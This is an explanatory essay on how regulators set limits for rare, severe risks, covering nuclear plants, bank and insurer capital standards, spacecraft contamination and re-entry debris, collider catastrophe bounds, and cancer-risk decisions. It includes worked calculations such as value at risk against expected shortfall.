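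In 2012 the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for the loss of all normal and emergency alternating-current power, whatever external event caused it. Operators first rely on batteries and other installed equipment, then connect portable pumps and generators stored on site. For longer emergencies they can get more equipment from depots in Memphis and Phoenix. This preparation is useful even without an agreed probability for any particular event, because the same pump can cool a reactor after a flood, an earthquake or a storm.

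The commission made these requirements permanent in 2019. Its staff had also wanted to require plants to protect the equipment against the larger floods and earthquakes that new studies had identified. The commissioners voted three to two to remove that requirement and decide the matter plant by plant. A flood larger than the old design basis could therefore damage the portable equipment as well as the plant. France went further by requiring a "hardened core" of emergency equipment that can withstand earthquakes with a return period of at least 20,000 years.

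Designers of new reactors can also use "practical elimination", which French and German regulators developed in the 1990s while preparing for a new type of reactor. They must show that an accident with a large or early release of radioactive material is either physically impossible or, with a high level of confidence, extremely unlikely. After the Fukushima accident, the European Union made avoiding such releases an objective for all new nuclear plants.

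For each accident that could cause such a release, designers look for a feature that would prevent it. If fuel melts while a reactor is still at high pressure, it can burst through the steel vessel and damage the surrounding containment building, so designers add valves that lower the pressure first. To prevent a hydrogen explosion, they install devices that combine the gas with oxygen before it reaches a dangerous concentration.

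The term "practical elimination" resembles the German constitutional standard of damage that is "practically excluded". In ordinary screening, an analyst can drop a hazard without adding any equipment. Under international guidance on practical elimination, however, a low calculated probability is not enough by itself, and designers must also provide physical features and evidence that they will work. Some countries also set a numerical limit. Finland, for example, expects the frequency of a large release from a new plant to be below 5 in 10 million a year.

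A safety demonstration depends on which events the designer has considered. A pressure-relief valve protects the containment only if it opens when the operators need it, but the same flood could cause a meltdown and disable the valve's power supply. Designers therefore must show that the valve would work in conditions worse than the plant's design basis, and how much worse is hard to determine when the hazard curve is uncertain.

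## Confidence levels in bank and insurance regulation

Financial regulators, like engineers designing a sea wall, must decide how extreme an event to guard against. A company's capital is roughly its assets minus its debts, and it absorbs losses before depositors or policyholders lose anything. Regulators choose a confidence level, which is the probability that the capital will be enough, rather than requiring enough to cover every conceivable loss. At 99.5 per cent over one year, capital should fall short once in 200 years on average, which an engineer would call a 200-year return period.

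In *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), the Basel Committee, which writes international standards for banks, explains why it does not require banks to hold enough capital for the worst case, the loss of a bank's entire loan portfolio in a single year. It considers this highly unlikely and says that holding capital against it would be "economically inefficient", because the money could go to profitable investments instead. The argument is about the cost of protection and does not imply that such a loss would be trivial.

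### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Let *L* be a firm's loss over some period and α the confidence level. Value at risk is the smallest amount that the loss has no more than a 1 − α chance of exceeding:

VaR_α = min { *x* : P(*L* > *x*) ≤ 1 − α }.

Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 1 − α of cases:

ES_α = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ VaR_*u* d*u*, with *u* running from α to 1.

Suppose two portfolios each lose nothing with probability 0.996. Otherwise one loses 100 and the other loses 10,000. The chance of any loss is 0.4 per cent, which is less than the 0.5 per cent that a 99.5 per cent standard leaves out, so both portfolios have a value at risk of zero. For expected shortfall, the worst 0.5 per cent of cases consists of the 0.4 per cent with a loss and another 0.1 per cent without one:

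(0.004 × 100 + 0.001 × 0) ÷ 0.005 = 80

(0.004 × 10,000 + 0.001 × 0) ÷ 0.005 = 8,000

Capital equal to expected shortfall (80 and 8,000) would still not cover the losses of 100 and 10,000. But the requirement rises with the size of the rare loss, so a firm that made that loss a hundred times larger would have to hold more capital.

Adding up value-at-risk figures can also understate a firm's total risk. A bank with two independent copies of the smaller portfolio has about a 0.8 per cent chance of losing at least 100, so its value at risk is 100. If it split the copies between two trading desks and added the desks' figures, it would get zero. Screening a reactor's hazards in small pieces hides risk in the same way. Expected shortfall does not have this defect. It is about 100 for the two copies together, less than the 160 the bank would get by adding the desks' figures.

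The main international and European standards use both measures.

| Standard | Measure | Confidence level | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvency II, European insurers | Value at risk | 99.5 per cent | One year |
| Basel, bank loans under the internal-ratings approach | Value at risk | 99.9 per cent | One year |
| Basel, banks' trading losses under internal models | Expected shortfall | 97.5 per cent | Ten days or longer |

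### Insurers and the 200-year standard

Solvency II is the European Union's rulebook for insurers. Article 101, reproduced in *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement* by the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, sets the 99.5 per cent confidence level for the capital requirement and applies it to all quantifiable risks. An insurer that falls below the requirement normally has six months to restore its capital, and supervisors take stronger action if it falls below a lower minimum.

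If 400 insurers each held exactly the required capital and the model were right, an average of two would become insolvent each year, whether or not their failures were independent. If the failures were independent, the chance of ten or more in the same year would be less than 1 in 20,000. If a single shock ruined all the insurers together, all 400 would fail in one year out of 200 on average, and none would fail in the other years.

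Real insurers fall between these extremes, since they own many of the same bonds and shares but insure different people. If the correlation between the insurers' assets were 20 per cent, the model that the Basel Committee uses for borrowers suggests that roughly 22 of the 400 would fail in a 1-in-200 year. Healthy insurers can usually take over the policies of one failed competitor, but they would find it much harder to take over those of 22 when their own investments had just fallen in value. The 99.5 per cent standard applies to each insurer separately and doesn't limit how many may fail together.

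A revision of Solvency II will apply from 30 January 2027, according to EIOPA (2026). Debevoise's *European Commission Adopts Amendments to the Solvency II Delegated Regulation* (2026) lists changes to how insurers value their liabilities and to the capital they hold against shares, but no change to the confidence level. According to the recitals published by Europalov, the revised directive will increase the amount by which insurers' capital exceeds the requirement, partly through better treatment of long-term investments in shares.

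Such changes can alter the real chance of failure while the official level stays the same, just as a new toxicity value changes the emissions allowed under a one-in-a-million cancer benchmark. An insurer normally holds capital against a fall of about 39 per cent in listed shares, but only 22 per cent for shares that qualify as long-term investments. The lower figure is reasonable if the insurer can wait for prices to recover, but too low if customers cash in their policies during a slump and force the insurer to sell.

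### Bank loans and the thousand-year standard

Banks expect some borrowers to default every year, and they cover the average loss from interest and provisions. Capital is for losses above the average. Under the Basel Committee's internal-ratings approach, a bank estimates each borrower's average probability of default, *PD*, and a formula converts it into the default rate in a very bad year:

*N*[(*G*(*PD*) + √*R* × *G*(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − *R*)].

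Here *N* is the cumulative normal distribution, *G* is its inverse, and *R* is a correlation that measures how closely borrowers' fortunes follow the economy. When *PD* is 1 per cent, the committee's rule for company loans gives an *R* of about 0.19, and the default rate in the bad year is 14 per cent.

A bank that holds $100 million of one-year loans of this kind, and loses 45 per cent of the amount owed on each default, has an expected loss of $450,000. Its loss in the bad year is about $6.3 million. It therefore needs about $5.9 million of capital to cover the difference, and losses should exceed its resources only once in a thousand years.

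If the true correlation were 0.30, the same resources would run out about once in 210 years. The Basel Committee chose a confidence level that "might seem rather high" partly to allow for errors in banks' estimates and in the model. The 99.9 per cent figure was therefore not a literal forecast of how often banks would fail.

The committee's other reason for the high level was that some of what counted as capital absorbed losses poorly. *99.9% - really?*, a study of the Basel II rules, found that only a quarter to a half of the required capital had to be able to absorb losses. It estimated that this part had only a 95 to 99 per cent chance of being enough, so an average bank could fail as often as once in 20 years. Counting the bank's interest income lowered the estimated failure rate but left it substantial. After the 2008 crisis, regulators required more of the capital to be shareholders'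 money, so these estimates do not describe today's banks.

American regulators have proposed to stop using the formula. The largest US banks now calculate their capital requirements twice, once with standard weights and once with methods that rely partly on their own models. In March 2026 the agencies proposed a single standardised calculation for banks with at least $700 billion in assets (Orrick 2026). These banks could no longer lower their requirements by estimating a smaller probability of default, but the new weights would not correspond to an explicit failure rate.

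The proposal would reduce the largest banks' capital requirements by about 5 per cent, whereas a 2023 draft would have raised them by up to 20 per cent, according to Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026). Banks and regulators still disagree about credit lines that a bank can cancel at any time, such as unused credit-card limits. Banks now hold no capital against these. The proposal would count 10 per cent of the unused amount, because regulators doubt that banks would cancel the lines in a crisis. Banks say this could make them offer less credit.

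Schroeder (2026) reports in *Bowman* that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote by the end of the year.

### Trading losses in 2007 and 2008

Before the crisis, banks measured the risk of their trading positions with a 99 per cent value at risk over ten days, usually based on the last few years of prices, which had been calm. In August 2007 the finance chief of Goldman Sachs said that his bank was seeing price moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. Under a normal distribution, even one such day would be unlikely in the age of the universe, so the bank's model of ordinary price movements was badly wrong. At the Swiss bank UBS, daily losses exceeded value at risk on about 30 days in 2007, whereas losses should exceed a 99 per cent measure on only two or three days a year.

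UBS also held large positions that its value at risk left out. It owned tens of billions of dollars of the supposedly safest slices of bundled mortgage debt, and for many of them it bought protection against only the first 2 to 4 per cent of losses. UBS thought losses would not go beyond that, so it treated these positions as fully hedged and gave them a value at risk of zero. They closely resembled the portfolio that loses 10,000 in the example. UBS lost about $18.7 billion on American mortgages in 2007.

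Better data would have corrected some of these errors, and in 2009 the Basel Committee added a second value at risk based on a period of market stress. But even a perfectly estimated value at risk lets a trader collect small, steady payments in return for risking a huge loss whose probability is just under the cutoff. The committee therefore moved to expected shortfall in its 2016 standard. BIS's *Calculation of expected shortfall*, the current text, requires banks to compute it daily at the 97.5 per cent level and to allow for the time needed to sell or hedge each position.

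The lower percentage does not weaken the standard. For normally distributed losses, expected shortfall at 97.5 per cent is 2.34 standard deviations and value at risk at 99 per cent is 2.33, so the two require almost the same capital. Expected shortfall requires more capital when large losses are more common. Under Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common model of volatile markets, it requires about 11 per cent more.

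The main objection to expected shortfall is that it is harder to test against data than value at risk. A supervisor tests value at risk by counting the days on which losses exceeded it. Over 250 trading days, a correct 99 per cent figure should produce two or three such days, and ten would be strong evidence against the model. To test expected shortfall at 97.5 per cent, the supervisor must judge an average from about six days, and one very large loss can dominate that average. In 2011 the statistician Tilmann Gneiting also showed that no scoring rule for forecasts reliably gives the best score to the true expected shortfall. Later work avoided this problem by scoring expected shortfall and value at risk together, but extreme losses are still scarce. The Basel standard sets capital with expected shortfall but still tests banks' models with value at risk.

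This objection is sound as far as testing goes, but value at risk is easier to test because it leaves out the size of the largest losses. Over 50 years, each of the two example portfolios would have about an 82 per cent chance of showing no loss. If neither had a loss, both value-at-risk figures would look accurate, and the data would not show that one portfolio was a hundred times more dangerous than the other.

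Neither the United States nor the European Union yet uses expected shortfall to set trading capital. The March proposal would introduce it in the United States, and the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) says it "better accounts for tail risk". The EU has postponed its version to 1 January 2027, the last delay the law allows the European Commission to make. The Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* announced amendments for the first three years, including a multiplier to offset capital increases for banks that would otherwise lose out. The European Parliament and the Council have up to six months to object, according to The Brussels Times' *EU adjusts Basel III rules to prevent market distortions for European banks* (2026).

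### Who pays beyond the cutoff

Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose their investment but do not have to pay the firm's remaining debts. Once a loss has used up the firm's capital, any further loss falls on its policyholders, its lenders or the state.

Suppose an insurer with capital of 100 is paid 5 a year to take on the portfolio that loses 10,000 with probability 0.004. Its shareholders keep the 5 in most years and lose 100 in the rare bad one, so they gain about 4.6 a year on average. Everyone else bears nearly all of the 10,000 loss, which averages about 40 a year. The deal therefore has an expected net cost to society of about 35 a year.

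Lenders and customers could discourage this by charging a risky firm more or taking their business elsewhere, but few policyholders can examine an insurer's portfolio, and depositors with state insurance have little reason to examine a bank's. Managers may hold back for fear of losing their jobs and the firm's future profits, but they would lose about the same however far the firm's losses exceed its capital.

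A capital standard makes shareholders risk more of their own money, but one based on value at risk leaves out losses beyond a cutoff, the same losses that shareholders would prefer to ignore. A limited-liability firm can have good private reasons for using such a cutoff without thinking that the probability of those losses is too small to count. It may know the probability exactly and still not care whether it fails owing 1 million or 1 billion. The firm's indifference is a poor reason for a regulator to adopt the same cutoff, since the public bears the additional loss.

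Regulators partly correct for this by requiring more capital from banks whose failure would do more damage. The United States adds a surcharge for its largest and most connected banks. The Federal Reserve has proposed adjusting the surcharge in steps of 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.5, so that it more closely follows changes in the danger a bank poses.

### Stress tests and public backstops

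In a stress test, the regulator specifies a severe recession or market crash and estimates how much each bank would lose. The test can expose a large loss that a bank's model excludes as too rare, because it doesn't require agreement on the scenario's probability. However, it covers only the scenarios the regulator has chosen.

On 30 September 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) announced final changes to its stress test. It will invite public comment on the scenarios each year and apply two market shocks to banks with large trading businesses, counting whichever causes the greater loss. From 2028 it will also average each bank's last two results. It expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing the total, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor,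 voted against the changes because he thinks they will significantly weaken the test and make banks less resilient.

A second market shock should help to reveal concentrated bets. Averaging makes requirements easier to plan for, but if a bank suddenly became riskier, its previous result would still count for half of the average for a year. Publishing more about the test lets outsiders find its mistakes, but it also lets banks look for risks the test will miss.

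The state covers some of the losses that remain, through deposit insurance, emergency lending by central banks and occasional rescues. The American insurer AIG had sold protection against defaults on mortgage debt, collecting modest fees for a loss it considered remote. In September 2008 it could not meet its trading partners' demands for cash, and the government eventually committed about $182 billion to keep it from failing. The government got its money back with a profit, but taxpayers had carried the risk of a much worse outcome without receiving any of the fees.

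## Limits on rare global or irreversible harm in space and physics

Some harms from space missions and physics experiments could not be repaired or compensated, unlike the failure of an insurer, where a government can step in and later get its money back. No government could clear Earth's microbes off Mars once they had spread, and nobody would be left to compensate if an experiment destroyed the Earth. Space agencies have set numerical limits on some irreversible harms since the 1960s, but physicists built their largest colliders without agreeing on a limit for the risk of catastrophe.

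### Microbes on Mars and the icy moons

A spacecraft that carried living microbes to Mars could ruin the search for life there, because scientists might mistake those microbes for Martian ones. In the mid-1960s the astronomer Carl Sagan and the physicist Sidney Coleman calculated how clean spacecraft had to be. They wanted a 99.9 per cent chance of completing the biological exploration of Mars without contaminating it, which left a 1 in 1,000 risk to divide among the missions. With 100 missions, each could have a contamination probability of about 1 in 100,000.

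A simplified version of their formula breaks that probability into factors:

*P* = *N* × *s* × *i* × *r* × *g*.

*N* is the number of living microbes on the spacecraft after sterilisation, *s* is the chance that a microbe survives the journey, *i* is the chance that the spacecraft reaches Mars, *r* is the chance that the microbe gets out onto the surface, and *g* is the chance that it multiplies there. Suppose a lander is certain to reach Mars, *s* and *r* are each 1 in 10, and *g* is 1 in 100. Then *P* stays within 1 in 100,000 only if *N* is no more than 0.1, an average of one living microbe for every ten spacecraft.

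The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, used this method in 1964. It set a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the chance that a lander carried a single living organism, and 3 in 100,000 on the chance that an unsterilised orbiter or passing spacecraft hit the planet by accident. The limits protected experiments more than Mars itself, so they needed an end date. According to the National Academies, planners at first defined the period of exploration by a number of spacecraft or experiments, and COSPAR later set it at 20 years, from 1968 to 1988.

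Nobody could measure *g*, the probability of growth. If it were 1 in 1,000,000 instead of 1 in 100, the lander in the example could carry 1,000 microbes instead of 0.1. In 1976 two Viking landers found that the surface of Mars was cold and dry, and in 1978 an American scientific panel judged growth so unlikely on many planets and moons that spacecraft going there needed no active decontamination.

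COSPAR then replaced much of the calculation with fixed requirements that depend on the destination and the type of mission. A Mars lander that is not looking for life may carry up to 300,000 heat-resistant spores on its surfaces, roughly the level that engineers reached on Viking before they baked the landers. Engineers can check the count by swabbing the spacecraft and growing what they collect. But they cannot estimate the probability of contamination that the limit allows without guessing at *g* again.

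COSPAR kept a probability limit for Europa and Enceladus, moons of Jupiter and Saturn with oceans under their ice. A mission must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of putting a living organism into such an ocean. In 2012 an American National Research Council committee recommended replacing this calculation with a series of yes-or-no questions about whether microbes could survive and grow, because the calculation multiplies several factors that nobody knows well, but COSPAR kept the limit. Engineers still both count microbes and calculate contamination probabilities, and the planetary protection handbook that the European Space Agency issued in July covers both methods (ESA, 2026).

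### Bringing Martian rock to Earth

Samples from Mars pose the opposite danger, that a Martian organism could escape on Earth. The European Science Foundation (2026) proposes limiting the probability of releasing a single unsterilised Martian particle at least 0.01 micrometres across to 1 in a million. The limit covers the first 100 years after the samples leave Mars, so it averages 1 in 100 million a year.

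The probability came from a guideline of the late 1990s, which applied it to particles of 0.2 micrometres, about the size of the smallest known cells. ESA later asked the European Science Foundation to review the guideline. The foundation's experts took a cautious approach because they could not predict how a Martian organism would behave on Earth, according to *Mars Sample Return Backward Contamination*, a summary of their work. In the foundation's *Mars Sample Return backward contamination* (2012), they reduced the particle size twentyfold to include viruses and the even smaller particles that carry genes between microbes, but left the probability unchanged.

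The foundation says the requirement is meant to "break the chain of contact" between the two planets. This is a reason to contain the samples, but it would support a limit of 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million equally well. The danger to people is the probability of a release multiplied by the probability that the released particle does serious harm, and nobody has a good estimate of the second probability. Mars rocks have been landing on Earth as meteorites for billions of years without any known harm, which suggests that the second probability is low. However, a microbe in a sealed tube would have a much shorter and gentler journey than one in a meteorite.

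No agency is about to test the limit. In January 2026 Congress effectively ended NASA's plan to fetch the samples that its Perseverance rover has been collecting since 2021. Semafor's *NASA won’t bring back Mars sample* (2026) gives an expected cost of $11 billion and a completion date around 2040. ESA's member states then asked the agency to cancel the spacecraft that would have carried the samples home, according to European Spaceflight's *ESA Member States Call for Cancellation of Earth Return Orbiter*. NASA will spend 2027 looking for a cheaper method, as Marcia Smith (2026) reports in *NASA Looking for New Ways to Return Perseverance Samples From Mars*.

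China may therefore be the first to return samples from Mars. It plans to launch Tianwen-3 around 2028 and bring back about 500 grams of Martian material around 2031, according to *China on track to launch Mars sample-return mission in 2028* (2026). A Chinese official has said that China will follow COSPAR's policies, and China is planning a laboratory in Hefei to sterilise the samples and assess their biological risk (David, 2026, *China Moves Forward on Mars Sample Return Mission*).

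### Falling rockets and satellites

Launches and re-entries threaten people more directly, and regulators can estimate the danger from the size of the debris and the number of people under it. For commercial flights, the FAA limits the expected number of deaths and serious injuries among the public to 1 in 10,000 for each launch and again for each re-entry. It also limits the risk to any one member of the public to one in a million per launch. Someone who lived near a launch site and faced the maximum risk from 100 launches a year would have an annual risk of 1 in 10,000, the highest that British regulators tolerate for the public.

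For an uncontrolled re-entry, the expected number of casualties is roughly

*E* = *A* × *D*,

where *D* is the average population density under the satellite's path and *A* is the total area in which a surviving fragment would hit someone. The Earth has about 16 people per square kilometre if the oceans are included, so a satellite reaches the limit when *A* is about 6 square metres. Because *A* allows for the width of a person, even a fragment 10 centimetres across contributes about half a square metre, and a dozen of them are enough.

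This limit applies to each re-entry separately, and large satellite networks involve thousands. A company with 30,000 satellites that each last five years would have 6,000 re-entries a year. If each were exactly at the limit, the expected number of casualties would be 0.6 a year, and the chance of at least one would be about 45 per cent.

The FAA gave an estimate of the same size in a 2023 report to Congress: by 2035, debris from the planned large networks could injure or kill 0.6 people a year if the networks grew as expected and parts of SpaceX's Starlink satellites survived re-entry. SpaceX called the analysis deeply flawed because its satellites were designed to burn up completely. It later acknowledged that a 2.5-kilogram piece of a Starlink satellite had landed on a Canadian farm.

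In 2022 the political scientist Michael Byers and colleagues estimated in *Nature Astronomy* that, under existing practices, uncontrolled re-entries of discarded rocket stages had about a 10 per cent chance of causing at least one casualty over the next decade. Many stages exceeded the 1 in 10,000 limit under government waivers. An operator can avoid most of the risk by keeping enough fuel to steer the stage into an empty stretch of ocean, but this adds cost and reduces the payload.

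### Strangelets and black holes

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, began colliding gold nuclei in 2000. Before it started, some people feared that it might produce a strangelet, a clump of matter containing strange quarks, which ordinary matter lacks. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one might attract nearby nuclei and convert them into more strange matter until it consumed the Earth. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) explains that a strangelet that decayed quickly or had a positive charge would not start this chain reaction. Most theorists thought the dangerous kind very unlikely to exist.

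Physicists also looked for evidence that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been striking the Moon for 4.5 billion years. If such collisions often made dangerous strangelets, the Moon should no longer exist. A group led by Wit Busza used the Moon's survival to set an upper limit on the risk from RHIC, and another led by Arnon Dar used the rate at which stars explode.

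Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied these bounds by the world's population, then about 6 billion.

| Upper bound for ten years of RHIC | Probability | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Busza's group, least cautious assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Dar's group, main result | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Dar's group, slow destruction of the Earth | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
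| Busza's group, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

Dar's group had called its results "a safe and stringent upper bound". Kent replied that a 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone amounts to 120 expected deaths, that no government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people, and that a risk-averse society should consider the small chance of killing everyone at least as bad. The 120 expected deaths are more than a million times the casualties that the FAA allows for a rocket launch. British policy on nuclear waste tolerated about a one in a million annual risk of killing a handful of people. Kent calculated that the annual risk of destroying the Earth should be far below 1 in 1,000 trillion to match that policy. Counting future generations would make the limit even stricter.

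However, an upper bound is not an estimate, and Kent accepted that the true risk might be zero. He asked only whether the bounds were reassuring by themselves. Busza's group first said they were, describing even a bound of 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised this, the group withdrew the claim, improved its bounds tenfold and relied on its theoretical arguments instead.

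In 2015 Kent suggested how the mistake might have arisen. If RHIC were nearly certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays should have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be e^−10,000, or practically zero. If the risk from RHIC were 1 in 10,000, the expected number of dangerous strangelets would be only one, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be e^−1, or 37 per cent. The Moon's survival is therefore strong evidence against a near-certain catastrophe but hardly any evidence against a 1 in 10,000 risk.

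Some physicists rejected the multiplication itself. According to Kent, Alvaro de Rujula, a member of Dar's group, called it "absurd". Others proposed an "asteroid test", under which an experiment is acceptable if it is less likely to end humanity than an asteroid is. The asteroid risk is roughly 1 in a billion a year. The main bound from Dar's group is 2 in a billion a year, so it would not pass the test. Kent also doubted the test because he thought an existing danger was a poor reason to add another.

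He gave more weight to the objection that his comparison ignores the benefits of research, which might include a discovery that saves many lives. A laboratory could reasonably use those benefits to argue that a small risk is worth taking, but they don't support Brookhaven's claim to the public that the risk was negligible.

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at CERN near Geneva, prompted similar fears about microscopic black holes. Most physicists expected the collider to make none, and any it did make to evaporate at once. The laboratory's 2003 safety report relied on this evaporation, which nobody had observed. By 2008 physicists had added an argument that would hold even if black holes did not evaporate. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) pointed out that cosmic rays strike the Earth and other bodies with more energy than the LHC can produce.

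The comparison with cosmic rays is incomplete because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would usually pass straight through the Earth, whereas one made in a head-on collision might move slowly enough to stay. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore studied white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop the fast-moving black holes. If stable black holes could consume the Earth quickly, those made by cosmic rays should have destroyed these stars long ago.

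In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the law professor Eric Johnson accepts that CERN's safety argument had changed, but objects to how CERN presented it. CERN presented its 2008 safety report as building on the 2003 one, although the new report no longer relied on black holes evaporating. The 2008 report also found "no conceivable danger", a stronger conclusion than Giddings and Mangano had drawn.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

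Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a very small calculated risk cannot be taken at face value. A safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe if its argument is sound. To get the actual probability, a reader must also allow for a mistake. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound,

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

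Suppose a report calculates the risk of a catastrophe as one in a billion. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is seriously flawed, and if it is, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The risk from a flawed argument is then 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's figure. The same correction would hardly change a calculated risk of 10 per cent.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and his co-authors cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Physicists make serious mistakes too. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it was 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. The strangelet calculation by Dar's group took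 about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once spoke of a black-hole risk from the LHC below 1 in 10^40. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, and a flaw left a 1 in a billion chance of disaster, the risk would be 1 in 10 trillion, and the original figure would have no practical effect on that result.

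A mistake in calculating an ordinary risk could just as easily make the figure too high as too low. But when the calculated risk is one in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower, while it could be much higher. Others worry that the argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it, so the two possibilities cancel out. The German court that dismissed the complaint against the LHC similarly required a coherent account of how the harm would happen.

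The argument also applies to itself, since it too could be wrong. But even if there is a 90 per cent chance that it is wrong and the reader should accept the report's estimate of 1 in a billion, the combined estimate is still about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

The hardest number to defend is P(*X* | not *A*), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider and that the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. With a population of 6.5 billion, the chance of disaster if it is flawed would then have to be below about 0.15 per cent, and they found no adequate case for a value that low.

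They may be asking for too much. Many flaws would change a result only slightly or leave the conclusion intact, and strong theoretical reasons for safety could remain even if one argument failed. In the RHIC case, for example, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, that observers can exist only on planets that have survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than physicists had assumed. When they corrected for this, they still found a risk below 1 in a trillion a year, lower than the earlier bound from Dar's group.

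P(*X* | not *A*) is still not easy to estimate, but *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) observes that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested expert judgments, because doing nothing is also a choice. A laboratory can also rely on several independent arguments, so that one mistake is less likely to undo the whole safety case. The LHC's arguments about evaporation and dense stars help in this way, but they share some physics, so an error there could defeat both.

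In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent recommended having one team argue that an experiment is safe and another try to refute that argument. He later added that governments should agree on an acceptable risk before an experiment is ready to run, with advice from experts who have no stake in it. Brookhaven had followed neither recommendation. American officials approved RHIC partly on the basis of the first version of a report by Busza's group. The group later withdrew that version's claims about acceptable risk, but more than two years after the withdrawal, in April 2003, the laboratory's website still directed readers to it.

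## Risk to one person and risk to a population

Kent's objection to the collider bounds came from multiplying a tiny probability by the number of people who would die. The same multiplication matters for everyday hazards. Suppose a food additive gives each of 340 million Americans a 1-in-1,000,000 lifetime risk of fatal cancer, while a waste site gives each of 1,000 neighbours a 1-in-10,000 risk. The expected number of deaths is 340 from the additive and 0.1 from the site. An agency that ignores individual risks up to one in a million would leave the additive alone but might order a cleanup of the site.

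These priorities could be right if the site were cheap to clean and the additive hard to replace. But an agency that looks only at individual risk would set the same priorities whatever the costs. In *Against "Individual Risk"* (2005), Adler criticises such tests for ignoring population size. If each person faces a one-in-a-million risk, a waste dump affecting 10,000 people has about a 1 per cent chance of causing any deaths, while a chemical in the drinking water of 100 million people is practically certain to cause some.

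American agencies have applied a risk threshold of one in a million to both small and large populations. *A Survey of Residual Cancer Risks* (Sadowitz and Graham, 1995) points out that FDA applied it to 200 million people who ate meat, while some EPA offices applied it to one hypothetical person with the highest exposure.

### How agencies decided 132 cancer cases

In *Cancer risk management*, an article in *Environmental Science & Technology*, Travis, Richter and colleagues (1987) studied how American agencies had handled this conflict. They collected 132 federal decisions on carcinogens from the Federal Register and the agencies' supporting documents and recorded, where available, the lifetime risk to the most exposed person, the number of people exposed and the expected number of cancer deaths a year. They used the agencies' estimates as given because they wanted to know how officials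 had responded to them.

For exposures of the general public, agencies had regulated every chemical that gave the most exposed person a risk above 4 in 1,000. With one exception, they had never acted on a risk below one in a million. The number of people exposed did not by itself predict well whether agencies would act. The pattern was clearer when the researchers compared individual risk with expected deaths and added 19 workplace decisions.

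| Lifetime risk to the most exposed person | Few expected deaths | Effects across the whole US population |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies always acted above | 4 in 1,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| Agencies never acted below | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |

Between these levels, agencies generally acted if the cost was below about $2 million per life saved. When they left a risk below the lower level alone, their usual reason was that it would cause few deaths. EPA used similar reasoning when it declined to regulate radioactive emissions from plants that make phosphorus. It called the risk to the most exposed people "relatively high" but also considered the cost and the low number of total deaths, a small fraction of one a year.

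The agencies adjusted only partly for population size. A lifetime risk of 1 in 10,000 among 10,000 people means one death, while a risk of 1 in a million among the 230 million Americans of the time means 230 deaths. Officials were therefore prepared to ignore many more deaths when the risk was spread across a large population.

The pattern also comes from a short period. Only six of the decisions behind the table were made before 1980, when regulators generally used one in a million as the cutoff regardless of population. The sample leaves out hazards for which agencies never estimated a risk. Travis and colleagues nevertheless proposed using the pattern as guidelines. They expected 1 in 10,000 to become the cutoff at many hazardous-waste sites, because few people live near them. EPA's 1991 Superfund guidance uses that figure as its usual cutoff for action, but has no formula for lowering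 it for larger populations.

### Accidents that kill many people at once

Cancers from a food additive would occur one at a time and might never be traced to it, while an explosion at a gas store could kill 100 people in a minute. According to HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, guidance for sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances, identical plants in different surroundings have the same hazard range but different consequences. Someone living 200 metres from the plant faces the same individual risk whether it has three neighbours or 3,000.

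Engineers describe the risk of large accidents with an F-N curve. For each number of deaths *N*, the curve shows *F*, the annual frequency of accidents that kill at least *N* people. Suppose that a plant has a fire that kills 10 people once in 2,000 years on average, and an explosion that kills 100 once in 100,000 years. The frequency of accidents that kill at least 10 people is

1/2,000 + 1/100,000 = 0.00051 a year,

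and the frequency of accidents that kill at least 100 is 0.00001 a year. A regulator can draw a line on the same graph and object if the plant's curve rises above it.

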